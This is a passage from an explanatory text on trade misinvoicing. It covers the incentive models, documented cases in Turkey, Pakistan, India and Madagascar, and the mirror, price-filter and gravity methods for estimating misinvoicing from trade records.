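### How import tariffs can lead to under-invoiced exports

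An import tariff can give exporters as well as importers a reason to lie. Importers who under-invoice need dollars from the parallel market, and exporters who under-invoice can supply them. In Braga de Macedo's model, a higher import tariff increases demand for these dollars and raises the premium, which leads exporters to smuggle a larger share of their goods. *Misinvoicing Trade & Informal Capital Movements* (Biswas, Marjit and Sarkar, 2019) suggests that hidden export earnings have financed hidden imports in India. In most years from 1960 to 2017, India recorded lower exports to the United States, and lower imports from it, than the United States recorded for the same trade.

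Biswas (2012), in *Import tariff led export under-invoicing*, argues that exporters may under-invoice even when there is no premium to earn. The argument concerns two countries with high tariffs, freely floating currencies and no export subsidies. An importer can save duty by under-invoicing, but the exporting country's records would reveal the true price, so the importer bribes the exporter to declare the same false price. With a 40 percent duty, declaring the $1.0 million machine at $0.7 million saves $0.12 million. If the two firms split this equally, the exporter receives $0.06 million.

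The importer first pays the hidden $0.3 million from its savings abroad. When those run out, it needs another source of dollars, because banks finance only the declared value and a very large purchase of currency on the legal market might attract attention. It will probably buy from exporters in its own country who hold undeclared dollars from similar bribes paid by their foreign customers, and who can charge extra for them. A high tariff can therefore create a parallel currency market in a country that has no currency controls.

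Biswas assumes that governments do not check export declarations, since exporters have no reason of their own to falsify them. This is the argument's weak point, because once bribes give exporters a reason, a government that already compares its import records with foreign ones would probably start checking exports too.

### Opposite lies under one policy

All importers in a country may face the same premium, but they pay different duties. With a 50 percent premium and no profit tax, an importer of machines with a 5 percent duty gains by over-invoicing, while an importer of cars with an 80 percent duty gains by under-invoicing. If each buys goods worth $1.0 million and misstates the price by $0.3 million, they declare $1.3 million and $0.7 million. The false prices cancel out in the import total, which is still the true $2.0 million.

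The machine importer can also sell the dollars it holds abroad to the car importer. Those dollars cost it 10.5 pesos each. The car importer needs dollars abroad to pay its supplier and saves 18 pesos for every one it leaves off the invoice, so both profit at any price in between. On balance, no capital leaves the country, because $2.0 million goes out and goods worth $2.0 million come in. However, the government collects 0.15 million pesos too much on the machine and 2.4 million too little on the cars.

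Bhagwati recognised that over-invoicing and under-invoicing could occur together, which would make the theory hard to test. He expected capital flight to be more visible in exports than in imports, because nearly all imports carry some duty, which discourages over-invoicing, while in many countries a large part of exports faces no heavy tax or subsidy. An exporter in the example gives up 10 pesos from the bank for each dollar kept abroad, while an importer facing a 20 percent duty pays 12 pesos to move a dollar out.

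India's devaluation of June 1966 may have reduced both over-invoicing and under-invoicing of exports. Exporters of artificial-silk fabrics had been over-invoicing to obtain valuable import licences, and the devaluation removed that incentive. Bhagwati notes that the resulting drop in over-invoicing made India's export performance look worse than it was. But Biswas and Marjit estimate that under-invoicing of India's exports as a whole fell between 1966 and 1967, which would have made it look better.

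### What the models leave out

The conditions apply to false values, and a trader may have better options. Misclassifying goods, for example, saves duty while the importer pays the supplier in full through the bank, so it can be profitable even when the premium is far above the duty rate.

The models also assume that anyone can use the parallel market at a known price. Someone who wants to move a large sum may find too few sellers, or may fear arrest or fraud. For that person, a false invoice with an official stamp could be worth more than the difference between the two exchange rates. In the models, other reasons for wanting money abroad, such as political instability or higher foreign interest rates, matter only to the extent that they raise the parallel rate. Patnaik and colleagues argue that duties explain less of the misinvoicing in fast-growing countries with low trade barriers, and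 they include political stability and interest rates among the factors related to it.

In Buehn and Eichler's model, the trader pays nothing to the foreign partner who helps with the false invoice, and if caught pays a penalty but keeps the gain. If the trader had to pay the partner, or if the authorities confiscated the hidden money, neither over-invoicing nor under-invoicing would be worthwhile within some range of the break-even point. For example, if the two firms' costs came to 2 pesos per dollar, an importer with a 40 percent duty would have no reason to over-invoice, even though the premium is 50 percent.

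Many false figures may be mistakes rather than attempts to profit. *Containing Tariff Evasion*, a study that matched French export records with Madagascar's import records container by container, found that more than two-fifths of importers reported in a way that increased the duty they owed. Some may have been moving money abroad or reducing their taxable profit, but mistakes would look the same in the records. Five importers accounted for three-quarters of the lost tariff revenue.

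## What have documented cases looked like?

### Export subsidies in Turkey

From 1980, the Turkish government encouraged manufacturers to export with tax rebates, subsidised credit, and preferential access to foreign currency and duty-free imports. The economist Branko Milanovic calculated that these benefits were worth around 20 percent of export value between 1980 and 1983, as cited in *Trade Regime and an Anatomy of Export Performance* (Celâsun and Rodrik, 1989). They were far larger for some products. In 1983, subsidies on metal products came to about 160 percent of export value, so $1,000 of declared exports brought in about $1,600 in benefits on top of the customer's payment.

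A devaluation in January 1980 had meanwhile almost eliminated the parallel premium. The export subsidy was now well above the premium, so over-invoicing exports was profitable. Exporters could buy the foreign currency for the fictitious part of an invoice on the black market, and Celâsun and Rodrik think this demand is one reason a premium reappeared. The black market had traditionally got its dollars from Turks working abroad, and the remittances those workers sent home through official channels declined. Some of Turkey's new export revenue may therefore have been wages that would have reached the country anyway.

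To estimate the false exports, Celâsun and Rodrik compared Turkey's export records with the import records of its partners in the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. They assumed that freight and insurance added 8 percent to the value of the goods and allowed three months for delivery. Turkey's figures were on average 4 percent lower than its partners' between 1975 and 1980, but higher every year from 1981.

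| | Average subsidy on manufactured exports | Turkey's figure compared with its partners' |
|---|---|---|
| **1980** | 22% | 9% lower |
| **1981** | 21% | 2% higher |
| **1982** | 21% | 11% higher |
| **1983** | 23% | 13% higher |
| **1984** | 15% | 28% higher |
| **1985** | Not calculated | 8% higher |

Subsidies don't explain the timing of the switch well, though they are the obvious explanation for the switch itself. The average subsidy was as high in 1980, when exporters still seemed to be under-invoicing, as in 1982. It then fell by about a third in 1984, when over-invoicing peaked. Credit may explain part of the timing. Real interest rates rose sharply in 1981, which made subsidised loans much more valuable to anyone who could show export orders. Exporters may also have needed a few years to learn how to exploit the rules.

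The largest gap was with West Germany. Turkey recorded 53 percent more exports to Germany in 1984 than the German figures supported. But Turkey's figures had already exceeded Germany's by about 8 percent in 1975–80, before the subsidies grew, so some of the later gap probably had another cause.

False invoices made Turkey's real export boom look bigger. Official figures showed its exports to OECD countries growing by 20.1 percent a year between 1980 and 1985, but Celâsun and Rodrik lower this to 16.1 percent. Turkey's total recorded exports rose by $5.0 billion in those years. About 9 percent of that increase was fictitious if exporters over-invoiced only their sales to OECD countries, or 17.5 percent if they over-invoiced equally everywhere. Even on the higher estimate, most of the growth was genuine, and much of it came from sales to Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. Trade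 fraud has also distorted Britain's growth figures. Nitsch notes that when the country's statistical office corrected its trade data for value-added tax fraud in 2003, it lowered its estimates of real GDP growth for earlier years by up to 0.2 percentage points.

The Turkish government largely failed to punish the companies involved. When it renewed the subsidies in late 1986, exports recovered and so did over-invoicing. Celâsun and Rodrik's evidence that exporters as a group over-invoiced is strong, because the change in 1981 is hard to attribute to bookkeeping, but it does not establish that any particular exporter lied.

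### Duty-free solar panels in Pakistan

Pakistani importers could bring in solar panels duty-free, so they could inflate the price without paying more duty. In February 2025, officials of the Federal Board of Revenue, which runs taxes and customs, told a Senate sub-committee that importers had over-invoiced panels by Rs69.5 billion between 2017 and 2022. *Over-invoicing worth Rs69.5b unearthed* (Ansari, 2025) reports that the panels came from China, but the importers paid companies in other countries.

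Pakistani officials investigating solar panel imports identified 80 suspicious companies and accused 63 of them of over-invoicing. Some of the companies barely existed as businesses. Dawn's *FBR details 'massive over-invoicing' in solar panels import* (2025) gives the example of Smart Impex, which declared a paid-up capital of Rs2,000 but put Rs3.39 billion into its bank accounts, including Rs1.54 billion in cash. One person named on a Rs14 million deposit denied making it.

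Customs auditors built these cases by reviewing panels that had already cleared the border. They alleged that Smart Impex had overstated prices by a total of Rs631.9 million on 59 declarations. The company had declared between $0.23 and $0.44 per watt, while the auditors put the true value below $0.22. Smart Impex had sent every payment to a single company in Dubai and then sold the panels in Pakistan for much less than it had declared.

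When these allegations first reached a higher court, the Sindh High Court granted the owner bail and held that the over-valuation "has yet to be proved" (Chaudhry, 2023, *Spl. Cr. Bail Application No. 89 of 2023*). Investigators had not seized any of the panels to value them, verified the invoices with the shipper, or found out what the company in Dubai was. The judge added that these observations were tentative and should not prejudice the trial.

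The judge also pointed out that customs had valued Chinese panels at $0.70 per watt until 2017, far more than Smart Impex declared in 2018–19. This is weak evidence that the declared prices were honest, because customs had set that value in 2013 and its figure by 2022 was $0.20. Customs withdrew the old value in 2017 and did not set a new one until May 2022, so officials had no current benchmark for most of the period in question. This helps explain how over-invoicing could have gone unnoticed.

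In a related case, investigators claimed that a director of another company, Bright Star, was secretly running a third importer. They relied on statements from two customs agents but had not put those statements before the court, and the importer's official returns did not list the Bright Star director as a member or director. Chaudhry (2024), in *Spl. Cr. Bail Application No. 32 of 2024*, again granted bail. The allegation that Bright Star itself had over-invoiced panels was part of a separate case.

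The authorities did better in administrative proceedings. In a decision reported in August 2025, a customs adjudicator fined 13 companies Rs111 billion (about $400 million at the time). According to the newspaper Business Recorder, the adjudicator found that all 13 were paper companies with dummy owners. They had received Rs140 billion in bank deposits, including Rs45 billion in cash, and had imported panels at a declared value of Rs120 billion. They then recorded sales of the panels for only Rs85 billion, using false names for the buyers. None of the accused came to the hearings, so nobody has tested the findings against a defence.

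The sums in the case are hard to reconcile. Officials and newspapers often describe the whole Rs120 billion as laundered, although much of it paid for real panels. The resale figures suggest an excess of about Rs35 billion, but that estimate depends on sales records that the adjudicator considered fictitious. Resale prices also normally include the seller's margin, so the panels' import value would be lower and the over-invoicing larger. The Rs69.5 billion figure, which covers more companies, comes from 6,232 import declarations, an average of about Rs11 million each. The alleged excess per declaration at Smart Impex was almost the same, which suggests many moderately inflated invoices rather than a few enormous ones. *Fake solar panel importers fined Rs111b* (Mufti, 2025) gives the value of the false imports as Rs1.2 trillion, which is ten times the figure in other reports and probably a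 misprint.

A government inquiry later examined why nobody had stopped the payments. It concluded that each agency had assumed another was watching, according to *Govt pledges AML action* (Rana, 2026). The companies regulator registered bogus firms with minimal capital and did not analyse their annual returns. Commercial banks cleared the inflated invoices for years, and the central bank penalised them only after a Senate committee intervened. The inquiry recommended criminal proceedings against bank officials who had helped the importers.

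Pakistan has since promised the International Monetary Fund that its agencies will share more data with each other, including customs records and reports of import payments. Comparing the countries in the two sets of records might have exposed the solar invoices even where the amounts matched, because panels shipped from China but paid for in Dubai would at least have raised questions.

Collecting the fines is proving difficult. Customs had confiscated 327 containers of panels, but officials expected to raise only Rs1.5 billion by auctioning them, just over 1 percent of the penalties. In April 2026, the prime minister set up one committee to discipline officials and another to oversee investigations and prosecutions, and asked for two special prosecutors. *PM orders action in Rs120b solar scam* (Mufti, 2026) reports that the government had not yet recovered the penalties or confiscated the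 assets. The amount allegedly laundered through solar imports was still unsettled in November, when the head of Pakistan's anti-money-laundering authority briefed senators. *Alleged money laundering of Rs 60 billion unearthed* (Daily The Patriot, 2026) puts it at Rs60 billion.

### When over-invoicing leaves no duty unpaid

The lack of a duty on solar panels made them cheap to over-invoice and complicated the prosecution. In the Smart Impex ruling, the judge noted that the owner had paid the duties and taxes due on the declared value. Since the charge was that this value was too high, the case did not involve evasion of duty. In the Bright Star case, the fraud charge required intended or actual evasion of duties and taxes. The ruling found it unclear whether there had been either, even if the director had used another company's tax number to import panels.

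Indian customs has met the same obstacle. An order of CESTAT, India's customs appeals tribunal, quotes an adjudicator who decided that customs could not confiscate goods for a false declaration of value if the goods were neither prohibited nor subject to duty. Without grounds for confiscation, the adjudicator saw no basis for the related penalty either. Customs had asked for a separate penalty for false statements in the import documents, but that request depended on over-invoicing charges the adjudicator had already rejected.

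In 2015 and 2016, Indian customs issued notices alleging over-invoicing on imports by companies in the Essar group, whose businesses include power and oil. The department's own adjudicator dropped the proposed penalties in May 2023, and the department appealed. The tribunal's order in the case is dated 6 May 2026 (Mohanty, 2026). The over-invoicing remains an allegation, which the adjudicator rejected, and should not be counted as a proven case.

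A customs law designed to protect revenue can leave officials poorly equipped to deal with over-invoicing. If the importer paid too much duty or owed none, the over-invoicing instead drains the country's foreign exchange, reduces its income tax revenue or harms the importer's other shareholders, and a different agency may have to prove that harm.

### Under-invoiced imports

In Pakistan, importers allegedly under-invoiced solar kits for a project in Sindh province. The Federal Board of Revenue told senators in January 2026 that importers had declared the kits at $16 to $23.40 each, while the World Bank had paid as much as $112.44. Profit's *Senate panel raises alarms over massive under-invoicing in Sindh solar energy project* (2026) puts the difference at $89 to $96 per kit. The board suspects tax evasion and money laundering.

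The comparison suggests under-invoicing but doesn't prove it, because the project's purchase price may include local transport, installation, guarantees and the contractor's profit on top of the foreign supplier's price. If the importer really paid about $20 and resold the kit for $112, the customs declaration was true and the project was overcharged. To show under-invoicing, investigators would need evidence of what the importer paid abroad.

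Customs did obtain such evidence in another case, against an importer in Lahore. The foreign exporter confirmed that the declared value was far too low and that the importer had not shown customs the real invoices. The Federal Board of Revenue's *Directorate General of Customs Post Clearance Audit unearths massive case* describes the documents customs had received as fake and tampered with. This is an agency's account, not a court's verdict, but the exporter's word is better evidence than a price comparison. Customs could get it only because the exporter had no part in the fraud or was no longer willing to protect the importer.

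The false fertilizer and book declarations in Madagascar showed that importers can reduce their import bill by misstating the product as well as the price. Nitsch reports an estimate by Chalendard, Raballand and Rakotoarisoa that customs fraud cost the country at least 30 percent of its non-oil customs revenue in 2014. Slightly less than half of the loss came from declaring goods as the wrong product. The estimate covers a whole country's trade in one year, which no prosecution could do, but it depends on how the three economists interpreted differences between Madagascar's records and its trading partners' records.

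### Antiquities that appear on arrival

Many countries forbid the export of cultural objects without a permit, while importing countries often charge no duty on them and may seize objects that importers do not properly declare. A trader therefore has reason to hide an antiquity from customs when exporting it but declare it truthfully when importing it. Nitsch describes a 2009 study in which Fisman and Wei looked for the resulting gap in trade statistics. They found that importing countries recorded more of these objects than exporting countries did when the exporting country was more corrupt, and that the pattern was especially strong for countries rich in artefacts.

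This is unusually good evidence of evasion on the export side, because the incentives at the two borders differ so much. It is less clear how much of the evasion is misinvoicing. Someone may have declared a statue as a garden ornament, which leaves a false export record, or may have taken it out of the country undeclared. Either would make the exporting country's recorded total for cultural objects too low.

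A permitted gateway was useful because the object needed a legitimate entry record in the country where it would be sold. The gain did not depend on exchange rates or subsidies.

### What the cases have in common

| | What the trader stood to gain | Main evidence | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turkey, over-invoiced exports** | Export subsidies | Partners' import records | Established for exporters as a group |
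| **Pakistan, over-invoiced solar panels** | Money moved abroad | Audits, resale prices and bank deposits | Administrative penalties imposed; recovery and prosecutions unfinished in 2026 |
| **India, Essar-related imports** | Allegedly, money moved abroad | Customs notices | Adjudicator dropped the charges in 2023; tribunal order in May 2026 |
| **Pakistan, under-invoiced solar kits** | Allegedly, lower taxes | Price paid by the World Bank | Allegation before a Senate committee |
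| **Madagascar, misdeclared imports** | Lower duty and value-added tax | Comparison of trade records | Estimate for 2014 |
| **Cultural objects, under-recorded exports** | Escape from export bans | Importing countries' records | Statistical pattern across countries |

Low duties appear repeatedly in these cases, but they helped traders in different ways. Pakistan's exemption made it cheap to declare inflated prices, while Madagascar's let traders avoid tax by declaring taxed goods as exempt ones. An unexpected rise in the recorded value of a duty-free import could therefore mean that money is leaving the country or that other goods are being imported under the wrong name.

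Access to cheap currency seems less essential. It was the whole attraction for the Venezuelan importers Forstater describes, but Turkish exporters could pay the black-market price for dollars because the subsidy more than covered the extra cost. The solar importers needed their banks to send money abroad, but the published findings deal more with unexplained cash than with the exchange rate. Someone with a large amount of cash to disguise may want an approved bank transfer even at an ordinary exchange rate.

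Shell companies were useful in Pakistan mainly as importers. A domestic shell importer protects its real owners because customs can fine it without finding anyone who will pay. The company in Dubai may also have been a shell, used for re-invoicing, but investigators had not established this. Misinvoicing does not require a shell, since a Turkish manufacturer could add fictitious exports to real ones under its own name.

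The goods were not always hard to price. Solar panels are mass-produced and sold by the watt, but their price was falling quickly and customs had no official value for them for almost five years. That was probably enough to keep an ordinary officer from challenging an invoice. In Turkey, anyone with the partner countries' import figures could have seen that the totals did not agree. Information that could have exposed the false figures existed in both countries, but the officials who approved the payments and subsidies either did not have it or did not use it.

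### Why cases cannot be added up

A list of cases reflects where investigators looked. Pakistani customs found the over-invoiced solar panels after its parent agency ordered an audit of the solar trade. An equally thorough audit of another duty-free import might have found as much over-invoicing, or none. A country that audits more will tend to report more cases, even if its traders are no less honest than traders elsewhere.

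Detected schemes are also likely to be cruder than undetected ones. A company with Rs2,000 of capital and billions of rupees in deposits is conspicuous to anyone who opens its file, while an established manufacturer that overpays a subsidiary by 5 percent would be much harder to spot. The solar importers' cases may therefore be good evidence of how misinvoicing works when supervision fails, but weak evidence of how it works when traders expect careful checks.

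Statistical studies avoid some of this bias because they cover whole categories of trade, but Nitsch points out that they too capture only an unknown fraction of false declarations. Nitsch also warns against treating their estimates as minimums, because honest trade that statisticians have attributed to the wrong country or product can look like misinvoicing. Studies of individual countries tend to concentrate on whichever practice was prominent there at the time, so counting these studies would not show which of the four types is most common.

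## How is misinvoicing inferred from trade records?

No database holds the true price of every traded good, so anyone estimating misinvoicing for a whole country needs a substitute. The main methods compare a declared value with the partner country's record of the same trade, with the prices other traders declared, or with the value a statistical model predicts. Any difference left after allowing for honest causes counts as possible misinvoicing, so an error in that allowance produces an equal error in the estimate.

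### The mirror method

The oldest approach is the mirror method, which the UN trade and development agency's manual, UNCTAD's *Towards a Statistical Framework*, calls the "partner country method". It starts from mirror statistics, which researchers usually take from Comtrade, a UN database of official trade figures. Global Financial Integrity's *Mirror Analysis Methodology* first pairs each country's record with its partner's for the same year and product. Products have six-digit codes from the Harmonized System, an international classification that divides goods into about 5,000 types. The group keeps a pair only if both countries reported a value and reported the quantity in the same unit.

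This stage excludes a lot of trade. When the WCO applied the method to South Africa's imports from 2010 to 2015, only about 45 percent of some 628,000 records had a usable match, according to UNCTAD's *Towards a Statistical Framework* (2024), the manual's companion volume of case studies. Estimating a national total then requires assuming that traders misinvoice unmatched goods at the same rate as matched ones. This assumption is doubtful because fraud can itself prevent a match, for example when the exporter and importer declare the same goods as different products.

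The second step adjusts for freight and insurance, since most countries record exports at FOB value and imports at CIF value. Suppose one country records exports of 100 and its partner records the same goods as imports of 118. If freight and insurance add 6 percent, an honest import record would be 106, which leaves a gap of 12. If they add 10 percent, it would be 110, and the gap is 8. The formula is:

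**value gap = recorded imports − recorded exports × (1 + freight margin)**

Raising the margin from 6 to 10 percent cuts the estimate by a third, and a margin of 18 percent would reduce it to zero.

The gap also depends on how researchers apply the 10 percent adjustment for freight and insurance. UNCTAD's manual converts imports to FOB value by dividing them by a ratio, here 1.10, which leaves a gap of 7.3. *Trade Misinvoicing: What can we Measure?* (Tandon and Rao, 2017) instead subtracts 10 percent from the import value, which leaves a gap of 6.2.

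The last step is to attribute the gap to one of the countries. A gap of 12 could mean that the importer over-invoiced or that the exporter under-invoiced. Researchers can't tell which from the two records alone, so they have usually assumed that one partner reports correctly. Global Financial Integrity uses advanced economies as the benchmark. It counts the 12 as under-invoiced exports if a developing country is selling to an advanced one, and as over-invoiced imports if the developing country is buying. Both count as outflows from the developing country.

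Tandon and Rao object that rich countries' figures don't match each other either. They calculate that gaps in trade among developed countries came to 9.5 percent of those countries' total exports in 2014. But much of this could be due to their freight adjustment, which takes 10 percent off imports. UNCTAD's manual cites a WCO finding that freight and insurance on American imports from Europe averaged only 2.2 percent in 2016. At that rate, an honestly invoiced sale would appear as exports of 100 and imports of 102.2. Taking 10 percent off the imports leaves 92, which creates a gap of 8.

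Their warning about double counting is harder to dismiss. If a study covers both countries in the example, it can count the same 12 as an outflow from the exporter and again as an outflow from the importer.

### Freight costs by product

A single freight margin for all goods is inaccurate because some goods are worth far more per kilogram than others. Schuster and Davis (2020), whose results appear in UNCTAD's case studies, estimated freight and insurance costs for 17 groups of commodities traded by 41 African countries between 2000 and 2018. For trade with other continents, these costs averaged 6.4 percent of the export value, ranging from 2.4 percent for gold to 10.9 percent for chromium.

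The table shows the false gap that a fixed margin would create in an honest sale with exports of 100.

| | Average freight and insurance | False gap with a 6% margin | False gap with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold** | 2.4% | −3.6 | −7.6 |
| **Copper** | 5.2% | −0.8 | −4.8 |
| **Petroleum** | 6.5% | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| **Iron** | 8.6% | +2.6 | −1.4 |
| **Manganese** | 10.7% | +4.7 | +0.7 |

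A 10 percent margin would make a country that exports gold honestly seem to be over-invoicing it, and a 6 percent margin would make an honest manganese exporter seem to be hiding earnings abroad.

Global Financial Integrity now predicts the margin from geography, trade agreements, level of development and type of product. This should give better averages, but individual routes still vary widely. In Schuster and Davis's data, the standard deviation for gold was about 2 percentage points, almost as large as the average.

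### Honest reasons for a gap

Freight is only one of the reasons why two honest records can differ. Others include:

- time lags, when goods leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries count them in different years;
- re-exports, or imported goods that a country sells on to another, which Canada includes in its total exports and China leaves out of its customs statistics;
- goods in transit, when the exporting country names the next stop as the destination and the importing country names the place where the goods were made;
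- classification, when the two countries assign the same goods to different product codes or use different editions of the Harmonized System;
- free zones and customs warehouses, which some countries count as part of their territory for trade statistics and others don't;
- confidentiality, as when some EU countries conceal their trading partners for fuel.

Weak record-keeping can add to all of these. A European Commission study of trade between the EU and Egypt found that Egypt's statistics office had not received every customs declaration. The office also treated Egypt's free zones as foreign countries and did not break down imports from them by product.

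Canada and China tried to explain the gap between their trade figures in a joint study that began in 2016. Over two years, their statistical and customs authorities exchanged data for 2014 to 2016. In trade from China to Canada, indirect shipments accounted for more than 90 percent of the gap in goods, and routes through Hong Kong and the United States had the greatest effect. Canada records imports at FOB value, so freight did not contribute to the gap, and making the usual deduction for it would have introduced an error.

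An indirect route can create gaps in trade records even when the sale is honest. If a mobile phone travels from China to Canada through the United States, China may record an export to the United States while Canada records an import from China. Canada's imports from China then seem too high compared with China's records. If the United States does not count the phone as an import, China's exports to the United States also seem too high, which creates a second gap with the opposite sign.

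Goods that take an indirect route may still be misinvoiced, however. They often gain value on the way because a trading house adds its margin, but an importer can produce the same pattern by re-invoicing through its own company in a third country. A statistician who attributes the whole increase to indirect trade could remove real misinvoicing from the estimate.

Re-exports can also conceal fraud. In another UNCTAD case study, Maga and colleagues (2023) describe traders in Kyrgyzstan who import Chinese textiles and sell them to Russia and Kazakhstan as domestic goods. The three countries belong to a customs union, so the false origin can save duty. The researchers' estimate of unreported textile re-exports was 8 to 10 times higher when they used the partner countries' data instead of Kyrgyzstan's.

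### Netting and adding

Gaps can be positive or negative, so the total depends on how the researcher combines them. Suppose the gap of 12 is in machines, and the same country's car imports are 9 lower than its partner's adjusted exports, a gap of −9. The total is 3 if the researcher nets the two gaps and 21 if the researcher adds their absolute values.

If both gaps come from false prices, the country's net loss is 3 and the total amount that traders misstated is 21. The two figures can differ widely. A UN study of Arab countries estimated that, excluding fuels, outflows averaged $27.8 billion a year and inflows $32.5 billion a year between 2008 and 2015. These add up to $60.3 billion a year but leave a net inflow of only $4.7 billion.

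Adding gaps regardless of their direction also adds up honest errors. If 100 products each have a recording error of 1, half upward and half downward, the net gap is zero but the sum is 100. Dividing trade into finer categories can raise the sum but never lower it. The Arab study ignored gaps below $1 million to limit this effect.

A single false classification can also count twice. If an importer declares cars worth 10 as tractors, recorded car imports are 10 too low and recorded tractor imports are 10 too high. Adding the sizes of the two errors gives 20, although the importer misdeclared goods worth only 10.

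UNCTAD's manual allows governments to add inflows and outflows if they want a single figure, but advises against netting them. Its newer instructions for reporting to the UN, *Methods to measure tax and commercial IFFs* (2025), tell governments to report the two separately, without adding or netting them, and not to average the results of different methods.

### The UN's improved mirror method

UNCTAD has developed a "Partner Country Method Plus" and a "Price Filter Method Plus". Rushenguziminega and Nastav (2023), in *Statistical Measurement of Tax and Commercial Illicit Financial Flows*, report that 22 countries tested selected methods for measuring illicit flows between 2018 and 2022. According to UNCTAD's *Tax and commercial IFFs* (2025), work to refine the methods continues in eight countries until 2026.

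The "plus" version of the mirror method mostly adds better data and more checking. National statisticians begin with the largest gaps and look for causes other than misinvoicing, one at a time. They check whether both countries count trade through free zones, convert imports to FOB value with margins suited to the product and route, and trace indirect shipments to the country that dispatched them. They then correct for time lags and other known differences, if possible by comparing detailed records with the partner government. They treat only the remaining gap as possible misinvoicing, and customs and trade experts review the result.

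If a large gap remains and the quantity data are reliable, the statisticians can give it less weight when the two countries' quantities disagree. Global Financial Integrity also weights gaps by quantity. The reasoning is that a large difference in quantity often means the two records don't describe the same trade. The Arab study used this formula:

**weight = 1 − (difference between the two quantities ÷ the larger quantity)**

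A gap of 12 remains 12 if both countries recorded 1,000 tonnes, but falls to 6 if one recorded only 500.

The weight leads to an underestimate when an importer underreports quantity, because hiding more of the shipment lowers the weight. Suppose a wholesaler imports 1,000 fans at $20 each but declares only 600. Ignoring freight, the exporting country records $20,000 and the importing country $12,000, so the true gap is $8,000. The weight is 600/1,000, or 0.6, which reduces the estimate to $4,800.

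The basic mirror method assumes that trading partners' statistics are accurate and comparable enough for gaps between them to indicate misinvoicing. UNCTAD calls this assumption "critical and highly unlikely". The additional steps make it more reasonable, but they require staff, detailed data and a cooperative partner, and many countries that suspect heavy misinvoicing may have none of these.

### The price filter

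A price filter needs no data from the partner country. It uses customs records of individual shipments and flags those whose unit price falls outside a range taken as normal. The analyst groups similar shipments, chooses a central price and sets an upper and a lower limit. For a shipment above the upper limit, the estimated over-invoicing is:

**(declared price − upper limit) × quantity**

For a shipment below the lower limit, the estimated under-invoicing is the shortfall times the quantity.

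Suppose customs has records of eight shipments of 1,000 fans each, at unit prices of $16, $18, $19, $20, $20, $21, $22 and $30. The $30 price is false, because the fans cost $20, so the importer has over-invoiced by $10,000. The other prices are honest, including the $16, which reflects a discount. The result depends on the range:

| Range taken as normal | Over-invoicing found | Under-invoicing found |
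|---|---|---|
| **Middle half of prices, $18.50 to $21.50** | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| **$20 plus or minus 10%** | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| **$20 plus or minus 25%** | $5,000 | $0 |
| **$20 plus or minus 50%** | $0 | $0 |
| **True amount** | $10,000 | $0 |

The narrow price ranges flag an honest discount as fraud, while the widest range misses the false invoice. When the filter does flag that invoice, it counts only the part of the price beyond the limit, so its estimate is less than the full $10,000.

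A common choice for the normal price range is the interquartile range, the middle half of prices. By definition, about a quarter of shipments fall below it and a quarter above, unless many have identical prices. The method will therefore flag some shipments as over-invoiced and others as under-invoiced for almost any product whose price varies, even if every trader is honest.

The central price can also be wrong. Amaral and Barcarolo (2020), in a study that UNCTAD summarises, used a filter that treated Brazilian soya bean exports as suspicious if their declared price was more than one standard deviation below a three-day moving average of declared prices. This gave potential under-invoicing of about $504 million, just under 1 percent of the exports. But about 99 percent of the transactions were between affiliated companies in places with favourable tax rules. If most of those companies underprice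 their soya, the average is too low and underpricing looks normal. Amaral and Barcarolo concluded that the filter should use a free-market price instead.

Market prices suit standard commodities but must be applied carefully. The price of crude oil ranged from $56 to $110 a barrel during 2014, so a filter based on the annual average could flag many honest sales. Gold has a well-known daily price, but unrefined bars can contain from 2 to 95 percent gold. In a study of Swiss gold imports, Carbonnier and Mehrotra (2020) therefore calculated the highest and lowest plausible prices from the gold and silver content typical of each producing country.

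Analysts also have to clean the data, which can remove the fraud they are looking for. Before applying a filter to South African imports, the WCO discarded extreme prices as possible recording errors. This is sensible because a misplaced decimal point in a large shipment could dominate the total, but an extremely false price looks much like a typing mistake. The WCO also removed any group with fewer than five shipments, which would probably exclude a machine built to order, whose price is hard for outsiders to judge.

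A price filter also misses small price misstatements. The importer who over-invoices six machines by 5 percent each would stay inside almost any workable range. The filter would also miss the wholesaler who declares 600 fans instead of 1,000, because the unit price is correct. It misses misclassified goods too if the declared price is normal for the false product.

UNCTAD's "plus" version uses the most detailed product codes and written descriptions of the goods, so that analysts don't compare a cheap fan with an expensive one. It bases the central price on a few days of trade, and commodity experts review the limits. Where possible, it also identifies sales between related companies, because UNCTAD treats mispricing within a multinational as profit shifting rather than misinvoicing. An abnormal price should count only if it fits a pattern of incentives, such as a high tariff that the trader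 would avoid. This could exclude many honest bargains, but the information needed about the companies is often hard to get.

### The gravity model

A gravity model uses characteristics such as the size of two countries' economies and the distance between them to predict how much they trade. Large economies close to each other normally trade more than small ones far apart. *Measuring illicit financial flows* (Paz, 2022) uses such a model to avoid assuming that one country's figures are correct.

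The first step is to estimate freight. Paz fits the model to each product twice, once with exporters' FOB figures and once with importers' CIF figures, using data from 173 countries for 2013 to 2016. Trade normally falls with distance in both versions. Since only the CIF figures include freight and insurance, Paz attributes the difference between the two distance effects to those costs. If *a* is the coefficient on distance in the CIF version and *b* the coefficient in the FOB version, then:

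**CIF value ÷ FOB value = distance^(a − b)**

The result is very sensitive to small errors. At about 8,400 kilometres, the average distance between capitals in the data, the formula gives a freight margin of 9.5 percent if *a* exceeds *b* by 0.01, and about 20 percent if the difference is 0.02.

Next, Paz estimates the true value of each trade flow. The estimated true value of the exports is the model's prediction for imports minus freight, and that of the imports is its prediction for exports plus freight. The difference between each of these values and the reported one is the estimated misinvoicing. Unlike the mirror method, this separates the exporter's misinvoicing from the importer's. In the earlier example, suppose the model puts the true exports at 107 and the true imports at 113. The exporter, who reported 100, has under-invoiced by 7, and the importer, who reported 118, has over-invoiced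 by 5.

This requires three assumptions. All traders who misstate the value of a product traded between the same two countries in the same year must misstate it in the same direction. The model must include every honest reason for differences in value. Exporters' misstatements must be independent of importers'.

The second assumption is especially hard to meet. A country may sell far more of a product to one partner than the model predicts because of a large contract or a single factory, and the method would count the excess as over-invoicing. The freight estimates are also implausible for about a quarter of products, where the difference between the coefficients had the wrong sign, implying that goods are worth less after transport than before. The estimates varied less when Paz repeated the analysis with broader product categories.

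Paz describes the results as an upper bound on misinvoicing, because they also include honest differences that the model doesn't account for. But they may not be a strict upper bound, because Paz fits the model to records that already contain false values. If importers routinely over-invoice a product, the model's freight estimate will include some of the excess.

### Matching lies

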